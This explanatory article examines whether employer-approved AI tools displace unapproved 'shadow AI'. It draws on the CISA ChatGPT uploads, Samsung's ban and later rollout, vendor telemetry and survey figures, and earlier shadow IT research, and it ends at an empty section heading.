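# Why approved safe AI tools often fail to replace unsafe ones

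## Approved tools, unapproved use and what displacement means

Employers who worry about how their staff use artificial intelligence often vet a chatbot or coding tool and approve it for certain kinds of work, so that staff can use it instead of tools they found themselves. Those unapproved tools are called shadow AI, meaning AI that people use for work without the employer's approval or oversight. The term comes from the older "shadow IT", which covers any hardware, software or service that staff use without the IT department's knowledge or approval. Governments and AI companies also offer safer substitutes to citizens and customers. All of them hope that people want the help more than a particular product and will leave a riskier product for a safer one that gives the same help, but people often switch only partly.

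### An exception at the US cybersecurity agency

In May 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala became acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the arm of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that protects federal networks. Soon after arriving, he asked for special permission to use ChatGPT, which DHS blocked for its other employees. That summer he uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. None held classified information, but some were marked "for official use only", a government label for sensitive material that is not meant for release. CISA's sensors flagged the uploads in August, and senior DHS officials then reviewed whether they had done any harm. The AI Incident Database's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version* (2026), a copy of Politico's original story, attributes this account to four DHS officials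 who spoke anonymously.

CISA disputes part of this account. Its spokesperson, Marci McCarthy, said that Gottumukkala had permission, that DHS controls were in place and that the use was short and limited. She also said he last used ChatGPT in mid-July, under a temporary exception that covered some employees. Hansen, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, points out that this timing does not fit the August warnings. Neither outlet quotes the agency denying the uploads. In a letter of 5 February 2026, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Gottumukkala why he had wanted the public version, what limits came with the permission and what the internal review had found. Later that month DHS moved him to a job at headquarters, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). There were other disputes about his tenure by then, so the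 move does not show how DHS judged the uploads.

DHS had its own chatbot, DHSChat, which keeps queries and documents inside federal networks, but the public record doesn't show whether the country's top cybersecurity official could use it. When DHS launched DHSChat in December 2024, it gave access to about 19,000 headquarters staff and to selected pilot users in ten operating agencies, according to the head of the department's AI Corps in Boyce (2024), *DHS’s Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*. CISA is a DHS agency outside headquarters, and the launch notice does not name the ten. By late June 2025 everyone at the Coast Guard, also a DHS agency, had DHSChat and could put "for official use only" material into it, according to Murray (2025), *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*. So the department had a tool suitable for these files weeks before the alerts, though CISA's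 staff may not have had access to it. Politico's story describes DHSChat as "now" approved for DHS employees, but that refers to January 2026. Gottumukkala may have had no access to it, or may have tried it and found it inadequate, so Grassley is right to ask about his reasons.

### Three kinds of substitute

The easiest option is to offer the product that people already use, under a different account. The employer signs a contract with the AI company, and staff log in through managed accounts, which the employer administers and can monitor. A personal account is one that the user opened and the employer doesn't control. ChatGPT Enterprise is one example of a product with managed accounts. According to OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), the business version adds data protection, control over who has access, and security settings that fit the customer's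 own policies.

An organisation can also build or host an in-house assistant such as DHSChat, often using another company's model. DHSChat users at the Coast Guard can upload up to twenty documents, save their chats and share a workspace with up to ten colleagues. The data stays within the organisation, but the organisation must keep the assistant good enough that people want to use it.

Outside the workplace, nobody administers the account, so the safer option is a consumer product or setting with stronger protections that the public is free to ignore. A modest example is the option OpenAI announced in April 2023 for ChatGPT users to keep their conversations out of model training, as Gordon (2023) reported in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. An employer can at least block the riskier tool on its own network, but an AI company cannot block a competitor's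 product, and governments rarely try, though Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT that spring.

Many organisations run more than one of these at once. A later list of permitted tools on MyCG, the Coast Guard's news site, includes both DHSChat and GenAI.mil, a military platform that gives access to Google's Gemini.

### What "unsafe" covers

People who call an AI tool unsafe may mean any of four dangers, and a substitute that removes one can leave the others in place.

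The danger in the CISA case is that data leaves the organisation. When a user pastes in a contract or some source code, a copy is stored on another company's servers, where the employer may be unable to find or delete it. The employer has certainly lost control of that copy, which is enough to break most confidentiality rules. Accounts of such leaks often also assume that the chatbot will repeat the text to strangers. That can happen if the chatbot's provider trains its models on what users submit, but in most reported cases nobody has shown that this happened.

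Unchecked output is a separate problem. Murray warns Coast Guard staff that the approved tools produce convincing text whether or not it is correct, and tells them to look for invented facts, code that does not run and citations to nonexistent works. In an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, described in UNSW BusinessThink's *Why boards should be nervous about the rise of “shadow AI”*, people who used AI on a task beyond its abilities did 19 percentage points worse than people who worked without it. This risk does not depend on who administers the account. The models in the experiment are long out of date, so the figure may not apply to current ones.

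*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools to carry them out, such as a command line, a browser or access to files. While a chatbot receives what the user pastes, an agent on a laptop runs with the user's privileges, so it can read and change whatever the user can. It may also install packages or leave behind scripts that nobody has listed. The danger depends mostly on the agent's permissions, and a user can grant far too many even to an approved agent.

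Finally, some products have weak safeguards. They may, for example, readily help with dangerous requests or respond badly to a user in distress. This can hurt the user or a stranger, even when no employer is involved. Safer consumer products mostly aim to reduce this danger, while workplace substitutes mostly aim to protect data.

### The same model can be approved and off limits

Whether an employee leaks confidential text depends on the account and the document, even when the model is the same. Suppose an employee wants a summary of a confidential contract and can reach the same model through a managed work account or a personal one. With the managed account, the employer has an agreement governing what the AI company may do with the text, and an administrator can see who has access. The personal account may produce an equally good summary, but the employer has no agreement covering the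 text and no record that it was sent. The default settings also differ. Gordon reported that when OpenAI announced its opt-out in 2023, business customers' conversations were automatically excluded from training, while consumers had to opt out themselves.

DHS drew its line this way. Boyce wrote that DHSChat used the same AI technology as commercial tools like ChatGPT and Claude. Staff could use the commercial tools only on public information, but they could use DHSChat on nonpublic data. Whether ChatGPT "is approved" therefore depends on the account and the material.

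An organisation also approves a tool at a particular time and accepts some remaining risk. DHS cleared commercial AI tools through a four-step review of privacy, civil rights, security and the terms of service. Its privacy assessment covered more than a dozen risks. MeriTalk reported that DHS described one of them, that it might mishandle personal information in a tool's output, as only "partially mitigated". DHS still let staff use such tools, as organisations ordinarily do when some risk remains. In June 2025 a new DHS policy ended the permission, and Coast Guard staff had to cancel their subscriptions. Nothing in the Coast Guard's notice suggests that the commercial products had become more dangerous that month.

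An unapproved tool can also protect an employer's data better than an approved one. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run on suitable hardware. An engineer who runs such a model on a work laptop without telling the IT department is using shadow AI by any definition. But as Canale and Soulis note, a model running locally sends no traffic to an outside provider, so the engineer's prompts never reach an AI company. That avoids the danger that most worries employers, though the output may still be wrong and an agent built on the model may still delete the wrong folder.

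### Adoption, displacement and mixed use

An organisation that introduces an approved tool usually reports adoption, the share of people with access to it who use it. Displacement, the fall in use of the riskier tool caused by offering the safer one, matters more for safety. Adoption can be high even when displacement is zero.

Suppose a firm with 100 staff introduces an approved assistant, and some months later 80 of them use it. The 80% adoption rate makes the project look like a success even though 70 of the staff still use the old, unapproved chatbot. Since 80 and 70 add up to 150, at least 50 people must be using both tools, which is called mixed use, and the number could be as high as 70. If everyone uses at least one of the tools, exactly 50 use both, 30 have switched entirely and 20 never took up the new one.

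How much displacement has there been? The example does not yet contain the answer. Displacement compares the 70 who use the old tool now with the number who would be using it now if the firm had never made the offer, and nobody observes that second number directly. Four different histories fit the same firm:

| Old-tool users before the offer | Old-tool users now, had there been no offer | Actual old-tool users now | Displacement |
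|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 60 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 70 | −20 |

In the third row, use of the old tool rose from 60 to 70 after the approved tool was offered, but without the offer it would have risen to 90 as AI use spread generally. The offer therefore worked, although a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that it increased use of the old tool. In the last row, the approved tool and its training sessions got people interested in AI, which they then went on to use elsewhere. An organisation can tell these cases apart only with a comparison group, such as a department that received the tool later than the rest.

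Counting users also misses how much they use the old tool and what they use it for. Suppose that all 100 staff used to paste ten confidential documents a week into the old chatbot, and that 70 still use it alongside the approved tool but now paste only one each. The number of users has fallen by 30%, while the number of documents has fallen from 1,000 a week to 70, or by 93%. That would be a large gain for safety, but a much smaller one if the remaining documents were the most sensitive, perhaps because the approved tool refuses them or handles them badly. Most of the surveys ask people which tools they use, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases. In a 2025 survey that Canale and Soulis cite, 70% named free public tools and 42% named tools from their employer. This implies that some people used both, but doesn't show how often or for which documents.

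### Samsung's ban and what came after it

The best-known corporate leak of this kind involved a tool the employer had allowed. In March 2023 Samsung let engineers in its semiconductor division use ChatGPT, and within 20 days it had recorded three incidents, according to UNSW BusinessThink. One engineer pasted in source code to fix a bug. Another submitted code for a test sequence that identifies defective chips, hoping to speed it up, and a third transcribed a recording of a confidential meeting and had the chatbot write the minutes. UNSW BusinessThink presents the episode as an early example of shadow AI, and Canale and Soulis also classify it as shadow AI, but the engineers had permission to use the tool. They had no rule about which data they could put into it. In the CISA case, Gottumukkala also had permission to use ChatGPT, and approval did not prevent that leak either.

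On 1 May Samsung told staff at one of its biggest divisions that it was banning generative AI tools. According to a Bloomberg report on the memo in The Japan Times (2023), Samsung was concerned that the data was stored on outside servers, that it would struggle to retrieve or delete it, and that other users might end up seeing it. In a survey Samsung had run the month before, 65% of respondents thought such services were a security risk. Samsung threatened offenders with dismissal, but it also acknowledged that the tools save time and promised in-house ones for translating and summarising documents. Gordon reported that Samsung called the ban temporary in a revised version of the memo.

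Samsung restricted outside AI services in one form or another for about three years and steered staff to its in-house platform, Gauss. In April and May 2026 it tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude with 2,500 employees and surveyed their preferences, Digital Today reported. On 12 June the division that makes its phones and appliances let staff use whichever of the three suited their work, according to Herald Business. Gauss stays in use alongside them because it connects to the company's internal systems, an official said (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*). On 21 June OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its coding agent Codex would go to every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea. That appears to include the chip division, where the leaks had happened.

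Samsung thus first allowed ChatGPT without safeguards, then banned it, then introduced an in-house assistant, and finally added managed ChatGPT accounts while keeping the assistant. UNSW BusinessThink interprets the return to ChatGPT as an admission that governed access protects data better than a ban. Samsung itself said that it wanted to give staff the best tool for each task and speed up its adoption of AI. Under the enterprise contract, data still goes to outside servers, which was Samsung's worry in 2023, but the contract provides terms and controls that a personal account lacks. In these announcements, neither Samsung nor OpenAI reported how many employees kept using personal accounts during the ban, or how many have since given them up.

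## How far approved tools have displaced personal accounts

Samsung's announcements left out how many staff kept using personal accounts, but some security companies that monitor staff traffic for other employers publish such figures. Netskope, whose software inspects its customers' web traffic, separates people who sign in to AI apps with a managed work account from those who use a personal one. It found that the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% between October 2024 and October 2025, while the share with managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The share who used both rose from 4% to 9%, so the share who used only personal accounts fell from 74% to 38%.

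Approved tools did win people over, at least among Netskope's customers. It is harder to say whether the tools reduced the use of personal accounts, because many more people were using AI by the end of the year.

### A smaller share of many more people

Netskope reports that the number of people using AI apps tripled over the same year "in the average organization". An organisation that started with 100 AI users, 78 of them with personal accounts, would have 300 a year later, 141 of them (47%) with personal accounts. The share using personal accounts would have fallen by 31 percentage points, but the number would have risen by about 80%. The number using both kinds of account would have risen from 4 to 27. For an employer worried about confidential files, the number matters more than the share, since any of those 141 people can paste a contract into a personal account.

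The number of people using personal accounts falls only if the drop in their share of AI users outweighs the growth in AI use. Their share fell from 78% to 47% that year, so AI use could have grown by 66% (78/47 ≈ 1.66) without increasing the number of personal-account users. AI use grew by 200%, so the number rose.

This calculation multiplies one average by another, which works only if organisations where AI use grew fast had about the same personal share as those where it grew slowly, and that is doubtful. For example, two firms might each start with 100 AI users, 78 of them with personal accounts. The first gives everybody a managed account and ends up with 500 AI users, only 10% of whom use personal accounts. The second offers no managed accounts and still has 100 AI users, 84% of whom use personal accounts. On average, the number of users has tripled and the personal share is 47%, as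 in Netskope's data, so the calculation gives 141 personal-account users per firm. The true average is 67, down from 78 at the start.

Real firms differ less than these two. Still, a firm that provides managed accounts will probably have more AI users and a smaller share of them on personal accounts, so the 80% is more likely too high than too low. The problem is smaller if Netskope pooled all users to get its 47%, rather than averaging across organisations, but it doesn't say which it did.

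Netskope (2026) published a similar count for its European customers, covering March 2025 to March 2026. The share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 79% to 43%, the share with managed accounts rose from 28% to 72%, and the share using both rose from 7% to 15%. Over the same period, the share of staff who used AI rose from 35% to 65%. The number of people with personal accounts therefore stayed at about 28 per 100 staff (79% of 35, then 43% of 65), even though employers moved most of their AI users to managed accounts. But the number with only a personal account fell from about 25 to 18 per 100 staff, while the number using both kinds rose from two or three to about ten.

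India did better. Netskope reports that the share of AI users there using personal accounts fell from 79% to 41% in a year, while the share of staff using AI rose from 55% to 82%. These figures imply that the number of staff using personal accounts fell from about 43 to 34 per 100.

| Netskope customers | Growth in AI users | Growth that would have kept the number level | Change in number of personal-account users |
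|---|---|---|---|
| All, Oct 2024 to Oct 2025 | ×3.0 | ×1.66 | +81% |
| Europe, Mar 2025 to Mar 2026 | ×1.86 | ×1.84 | +1% |
| India, over one year | ×1.49 | ×1.93 | −23% |

The share of AI users on personal accounts fell by similar amounts in all three rows. The results differ mostly because AI use had less room to grow in India, where over half the staff already used it. Once nearly everyone in a company uses AI, any further drop in that share means fewer people are using personal accounts.

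The rows do not share a base, however. In the first report, 15% of staff in the average organisation used AI apps in a given month of 2025. In the European report, 35% already did so in March 2025, a share that cannot triple without passing 100%. Netskope must have counted more products, or different customers, in the later report. The narrower count exaggerates growth if people were already using AI in products it left out, which is another reason to treat the 80% as a rough upper figure.

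In Netskope's AI report of July 2026, as IT Brief Australia describes it, 30% of AI users use only personal accounts and another 14% use both personal and company accounts, for a total of 44%. Shadow AI use stopped falling around March 2026 and has edged up since, so Europe's 43% dates from about when the improvement stopped. Meanwhile, the share of staff who use AI in a given week rose from 34% to 59%. If that growth continues while the personal share stays flat, the number of personal-account users will rise again.

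These figures don't measure displacement, because the telemetry has no comparison group. In the organisation that ended the year with 141 personal-account users, AI use might have tripled even without the rollout, with 78% of users still on personal accounts. That would have made 234 personal-account users, so the managed accounts would have displaced 93. Alternatively, the number might have stayed at 78 without the rollout, which led another 63 people to use personal accounts by getting them interested in AI. Displacement would then be minus 63. The telemetry fits both scenarios, though the first seems closer to the truth given how fast AI use spread everywhere. Netskope's customers also tightened their controls on personal apps during the year, so some people may have switched because of the controls rather than the appeal of the approved tool.

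Use per person also grew, as prompts per organisation rose from 3,000 to 18,000 a month, twice as fast as the number of users. Detected violations of data policy only doubled, to an average of 223 a month, so detected violations per prompt fell by two thirds. This fall may not mean that use became safer, because half of Netskope's customers have no enforceable data policy for AI apps, and Netskope thinks the true increase in violations was larger. Its published count also combines personal and managed accounts, so readers can't tell from it whether the worst leaks moved from one to the other.

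Netskope has a commercial interest in these findings, and its European report recommends five of its own products by name. Evidence that a large problem remains helps sell them, and so does evidence that controls work. The fall in the personal-account share is probably real, though, because a company that profits from worry about shadow AI had no need to report it so prominently.

### Why a survey finds 88%

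The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in the first quarter of 2026. Of those whose employer gave them AI tools, 88% also used personal AI tools for business tasks. This seems at first to contradict Netskope's figure of 9%.

Netskope's 9% and Gartner's 88% conflict partly because they have different denominators. Netskope's figure is the share of all AI users who used both managed and personal accounts, and many of those users had no managed account. Among managed-account users, the share who also used a personal account was 9 out of 62, or about 15%. For Europe it was 15 out of 72, or about 21%. These shares are the ones to compare with Gartner's 88%, and both had fallen slightly from a year earlier, when they were 16% and 25%. Netskope describes the overlap as growing and takes it as a sign that managed tools lack convenience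 or features, but the overlap grew because more people had managed accounts.

That still leaves a gap between roughly 20% and 88%. Gartner relies on self-reports, and its announcement gives no time limit for the question, so somebody who used a personal chatbot for one work email last autumn can truthfully answer yes. Netskope tracks AI users month by month. The length of the window makes a big difference. In monitoring data from the browser-security company LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026), 18% of staff used AI in a given week, 30% in a month, 41% in a quarter and 48% over a longer period.

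An employee can photograph a document with a phone and ask ChatGPT about it over a mobile connection, without using the employer's network. Half the respondents in PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) had used a personal device to complete work with AI. Some of them may have signed in to an approved account on that device, so at most half had used AI in this hidden way.

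By a rough estimate, these two explanations together account for most, but not all, of the gap between 15% and 88%. In one month, 15% of managed-account users were seen on a personal account. Lengthening the window by the same proportion as in LayerX's data raises that to about 23%. If half of the remaining users had a personal account on their own phone and used it, the total would be a little over 60%.

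Differences between the two samples explain some of the remaining gap. Netskope's data cover only companies that pay for traffic monitoring, which are probably stricter than most. Gartner's 88% covers people with employer-provided AI, and its Australian results suggest an even narrower base. Gartner (2026) surveyed 574 people in Australia, and 38% of them, or about 218, had employers who expected them to use AI at work. The Australian equivalent of the 88% figure is 86%, and it describes only this group, who are probably keener on AI than other workers.

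Gartner and Netskope may also define "personal" differently. Netskope classifies people by whether their login belongs to the organisation. LayerX found that 14% of conversations under a corporate login used a personal licence, for example when someone signs up for a free plan with a work email address. A system that checks only the login would count that person as managed, but they might well describe the tool as personal in a survey.

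Gartner also has a commercial interest, since its announcement of the 88% figure leads to advice for heads of HR and technology, and clients can buy the full study. The figure is best read as the share of keen AI users who at least sometimes go outside the approved tool. It doesn't measure how much of their work they do with other tools.

### What other surveys and monitoring data measure

The 70% for free public tools and 42% for employers' tools that Canale and Soulis cited come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), an academic survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Respondents who use AI at work could tick several ways they get access to it, and 18% ticked public tools that they pay for. The first two figures imply that between 12% and 42% of these AI users used both free tools and their employer's, which is between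 29% and 100% of those with an employer's tool. Gartner's 88% fits in that range. The 16% from Netskope's data for late 2024, around the time of the survey, falls below it, which supports the suspicion that network monitoring misses a good deal.

Using a free public tool is not always against the rules. DHS staff, for example, had permission to use commercial chatbots on public information. Gillespie and colleagues also asked about a riskier practice, uploading company information to public AI tools. About 48% of respondents had done this at some time, but only 34% said they did it at least "sometimes". KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that earns money from advising companies on AI, helped pay for the survey. The university team says it worked independently, and it warns that people may under-report misbehaviour even in an anonymous survey.

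The most quoted figure is much weaker. It comes from *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, which MIT's Project NANDA published that August. According to headlines about it, staff at 90% of companies use personal AI tools, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. Lichtenberg (2025), in *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming*, reports that the researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed over 300 public AI projects. Fortune (2025), the magazine that ran Lichtenberg's article, had described the sample a day earlier as 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. Senior leaders also can't report reliably on AI use that staff hide from them.

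VentureBeat criticised the press for focusing on the MIT report's figure that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail and missing the spread of AI among staff. But VentureBeat then misreported "90% of companies" as 90% of employees, a far bigger claim. A company may count towards the 90% if just one employee uses a personal tool. If a random 2.3% of employees used one, about 90% of firms with 100 staff would have at least one user. The MIT figure could therefore reflect very widespread shadow AI or hardly any. Lichtenberg names no sponsor for the study.

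Harmonic Security's *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026) found that 64.5% of the activity on personal AI accounts was work. The rest was personal use, such as questions about recipes and holidays. *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study* (Salivio, 2026) misreported this as employees using personal accounts for work 64.5% of the time. That wording suggests that about two thirds of AI-assisted work happens on personal accounts, which the figure doesn't measure. Netskope's data may likewise include personal accounts that people use on office networks but not for work.

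Harmonic, which sells software that monitors AI use in the browser, sampled 1.9 million minutes of AI sessions at client companies over seven weeks to April 2026. A language model sorted them into business, personal and ambiguous use. The figures allow a rough estimate of the share that Salivio's sentence seems to describe. Personal use made up 13.3% of all minutes, and 45.4% of that took place on free or consumer accounts, so personal use of those accounts made up about 6% of all minutes. If those minutes are the 35.5% of personal-account activity that isn't work, then work on those accounts comes to about 11% of all minutes. Work on all accounts made up 74.6%, so roughly 15% of AI-assisted work ran through personal accounts.

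Other numbers from the same study imply a higher share for enterprise plans. Legal departments accounted for 19.5% of all AI hours and 32.3% of enterprise-plan hours, and they did 81% of their own AI work on enterprise plans, according to Salivio. These figures imply that enterprise plans carried about 49% of all hours. Even if every other hour had run on a personal account, only about 44% of the work would have happened there. The same calculation for sales and marketing gives enterprise plans 68% of the hours, so Harmonic's published figures are not quite consistent. None of them supports its warning that companies which govern only their own accounts govern "a minority of where work actually happens".

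Departments differ widely from the average, however. Sales and marketing teams did only 39% of their AI work on enterprise plans, and operations teams did 18%. A company could report high overall use of enterprise plans while its sales staff paste customer lists into free chatbots.

An older Harmonic dataset comes closer to measuring what employers worry about, which is staff exposing sensitive data. Harmonic Security's *Over a Quarter (26%) of Uploads to GenAI Tools Contain Sensitive Data* covers three million prompts and uploads between July and September 2025. Personal accounts were involved in 12% of the cases in which staff exposed sensitive data. Harmonic says the data come from "security-conscious enterprises", so 12% is probably low for companies in general.

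LayerX reports that 47% of AI conversations at its customers ran under personal logins. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure to two decimal places, but this isn't independent confirmation because Akamai bought LayerX and took the numbers from it. Netskope also reports 47%, but the match doesn't mean much because Netskope counts people and LayerX counts conversations. Those shares can differ a lot, since half of LayerX's users had 12 conversations or fewer, while the top 5% had at least 144. A few heavy users with personal accounts could produce much of LayerX's 47%.

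LayerX's figure rises from 47% to about 55% if conversations under a corporate login but on a personal licence also count as unmanaged. Personal logins accounted for 62% of ChatGPT conversations but only 9% of those with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies buy along with their office software. LayerX recommends blocking personal accounts and sells a tool that does so. LayerX's executive summary doesn't include the number of companies monitored or the dates.

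The highest figure for outright rule-breaking comes from a survey for PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures. In April 2026, Wakefield Research polled 1,250 office workers outside IT in the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan, all at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Of those who had ever used AI for work, 66% had at some point used a tool that they believed company policy did not allow. The published results don't show how many of them had an approved tool at the time, so some may have had nothing to switch to.

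The PagerDuty survey is hard to trust because 48% of the rule-breakers said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. If 66% of office workers who use AI for work broke the rules, nearly a third of all such workers would have been through a formal procedure over it. Perhaps respondents counted an automatic pop-up as a warning. More likely, some of them agreed with statements in the online questionnaire whether or not they were true, in which case the 66% is too high as well.

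These sources leave little doubt that mixed use is common. The low estimates, about one in five managed-account users, come from monitoring work devices at careful companies for a month or two. The high estimates come from surveys that asked people whether they had ever done it. Monitoring is better evidence of what happens on company laptops, but only the surveys cover phones. All of these sources describe who uses which tools, but none shows what the approved tool changed.

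### A study that would measure displacement

Comparing people who have an approved tool with people who don't is misleading. The most representative of these surveys for one country is by the research organisation Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, who questioned a random sample of 2,021 American adults in March 2026. In Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), 76% of employed AI users with an employer-paid subscription used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for themselves and 38% of those on free plans. The subscription may have caused the work use, but it is just as possible that heavy users asked their employer for a subscription. Epoch AI says it cannot tell which from its data.

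Comparisons of company policies also leave cause and effect unclear. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees were more likely to report misuse, such as uploading sensitive files, if their employer had banned generative AI (67%) than if it had no policy (33%). Bans may provoke misuse, or companies may impose them after discovering misuse.

A company could determine whether a managed assistant displaces personal accounts by staggering its rollout. If it plans to give everyone the assistant within a year, it could draw lots to decide which teams get it now and which get it six months later. It should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because colleagues share tools and copy each other's habits. The waiting teams serve as the comparison group. Both groups have the same rules, training and blocks on personal accounts throughout, so the assistant is the only difference between them.

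The company would measure personal-account use in both groups before the rollout and again just before the waiting teams get the assistant. Monitoring work laptops would capture some of this use, and an anonymous survey about phones would capture some of the rest. The company has to count everybody in the early teams, including those who never open the assistant, or it would be comparing enthusiasts in those teams with everyone in the waiting teams. If 40 out of 100 people in the waiting teams use personal accounts for work at the end, and 31 out of 100 do in the early teams, displacement is 9 people per 100 staff. Better still, the company would count the confidential documents that people send to personal accounts.

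The company could also use a second draw to block personal accounts for half the teams in each group. That would separate the effect of the approved tool from the effect of the block, two effects that are combined in telemetry like Netskope's.

Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% with the usual statistical safeguards takes about 350 people in each group, or closer to 700 if the calculation allows for teammates behaving alike, so the company doesn't have to be enormous. Samsung's trial with 2,500 employees would have been large enough, but judging by the reported results, Samsung only asked them which product they liked.

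None of the surveys or monitoring reports above used this design, but the security vendors already hold the data to get fairly close without an experiment. Netskope could compare the change in personal-account use after a customer introduced managed accounts with the change over the same period at customers that had not yet introduced them. This comparison would still be misleading if companies tend to buy managed accounts just when personal use is rising quickly. Even so, it would be much better evidence about displacement than an average over all customers, and Netskope's reports contain only the averages.

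## What earlier research on shadow IT found

Long before ChatGPT, office workers kept customer lists in private spreadsheets, built databases the IT department didn't know about and carried files on unencrypted USB sticks. Researchers have studied such workarounds for about two decades. They have asked why staff avoid the official system and what employers do when they find out, which traffic data like Netskope's can't show. They mostly haven't measured displacement either.

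### Why staff go around official systems

Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 academic publications published between January 2000 and August 2018 and recorded the causes each one named. The two most common, each named in 41% of publications, were shortcomings of the official system and a poor fit between the IT department and the rest of the business. In a poor fit, IT staff don't understand the work and users get too little training. Next came employees' own drive to perform well, together with the example of colleagues (30%), followed by slow IT departments (21%) and the hope of saving money (19%). Workarounds also became easier as cloud services and smartphones spread (21%) and staff grew more skilled (17%). Less common causes were a lack of rules (12%) and staff not knowing the rules (8%).

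These percentages show how often researchers wrote about each cause, not how often each cause leads people to use shadow IT. More than half of the publications drew on case interviews, and people who have broken a rule have an incentive to blame the official system. Ignorance of the rules may matter more than the 8% figure suggests, since one study in the review found that 80% of employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so.

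The publications mentioned higher productivity as often as security and privacy risks (33% each). They also often mentioned innovation as a benefit (25%) and poor links to official systems and inconsistent data as drawbacks (28%). Opinions depend a lot on whom researchers ask. In one of the studies, all ten IT managers raised security threats, but only four of the ten business managers were concerned about them.

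Klotz and colleagues distinguish shadow IT from what they call business-managed IT. In both cases, a department or an individual obtains or runs software without leaving it to the IT department. Shadow IT is covert, whereas the IT department knows about business-managed IT and may share the work of running it. A customer database kept as shadow IT therefore becomes business-managed IT when somebody tells the IT department about it. The employer can then assess the risks and decide who should look after the software or whether to shut it down. Similarly, if a sales team that pays for its own chatbot subscription registers it with the IT department, the employer at least knows where the customer data goes.

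Faulty official systems were among the most common explanations for shadow IT, but only 5% of the publications discussed fixing them, compared with 27% that discussed rules and 22% that discussed monitoring. In one study, Haag and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning the mandatory system would probably not stop shadow use, because people who used a shadow system found the mandatory system just as useful as non-users did.

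That conclusion goes too far. Equal ratings suggest that dislike of the official system isn't what set the shadow users apart, but they may still have found the alternative better. An employer that improves its tool from poor to decent may win nobody over if the outside tool is excellent. The ratings don't show whether matching the outside tool would win people over.

### What happens once the employer finds out

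Employers often keep a shadow system after they discover it. Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020), in *Leaving the Shadow*, traced 27 such systems at 17 organisations based in Germany and Switzerland, including banks, insurers and a recycling firm. They held 35 interviews with 29 people who had built, used or overseen the systems, mostly in 2015 and 2016. In each case, the employer phased out the system without a successor, replaced it with another, handed it to the IT department or left it with the business unit that had created it.

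The researchers noted whether each system had technical faults, such as an outdated platform or poor connections to other software. They also noted "social" faults, such as dependence on one employee or supplier, missing documentation or poor support. Then they compared how widely people used each system, how much its task mattered, how strict the IT rules were and whether the business and IT sides trusted each other. They looked for combinations of these conditions that occurred at least twice with the same result, and 22 of the 27 systems fitted one.

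| Outcome | Systems | Faults | Setting in the recurring combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-out | 4 | Both kinds in all 4 | Few users, unimportant task, loose rules, distrust |
| Replacement | 11 | Both kinds in 10, technical only in 1 | Few users, important task; distrust in 5 cases, trust in 4 |
| Continued under IT | 4 | None in 3, technical only in 1 | Many users, important task, strict rules, distrust |
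| Continued under the business unit | 8 | None in 7, technical only in 1 | Important task, loose rules, distrust; many users in 2 cases, few in 5 |

Faults explain nearly all the decisions to keep or drop a system. The employers dropped all 14 systems that had both kinds of fault, and kept all ten that had neither and two of the three that had only technical faults. Size also mattered. They dropped 13 of the 19 small systems but only two of the eight large ones, which other software and daily routines depended on.

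A subsidiary of the recycling firm had hired a consultant to put route-planning computers in its trucks, because the IT department had neither the resources nor the will to build anything. The devices ran on Windows CE, which soon became outdated, and the software company went bankrupt. The firm phased out the system without replacing it, partly because a much larger IT project was coming.

At a mid-sized bank, by contrast, a shadow system that delivered market data to many departments worked well. The bank's policy was to centralise such systems, so the IT department took this one over. At another bank, where the rules were looser, the marketing unit had a customer database that also worked well. The unit refused to give up control and kept developing the database with an outside consultant, though it let the IT department register it.

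Trust made replacing shadow systems smoother. An employee at an IT services firm had built a planning database that nobody else could maintain and that helped cause serious planning errors. The firm involved the employee in building the successor instead of treating them as a culprit, and the employee willingly shared what they knew. Where there was no trust, replacement looked more like a hostile takeover and left resentment.

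Replacing a shadow system did not always end workarounds. One company replaced a widely used shadow system for customer relations, and the switch succeeded partly because staff had built extra Excel sheets to supplement the new official system. An employer that counted only replaced systems would record this as a success, even though some of the work had moved into spreadsheets.

There is some reason to doubt the neat pattern of faults. The researchers usually had one person's account of each system, often with no documents to check it against, and people explaining why a system was scrapped tend to remember what was wrong with it. The interviewees also chose cases they thought were critical or revealing. The study is good evidence that all four outcomes happen, but its replacement rate of 41% (11 of 27) shouldn't be generalized to other companies.

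### The compliance budget

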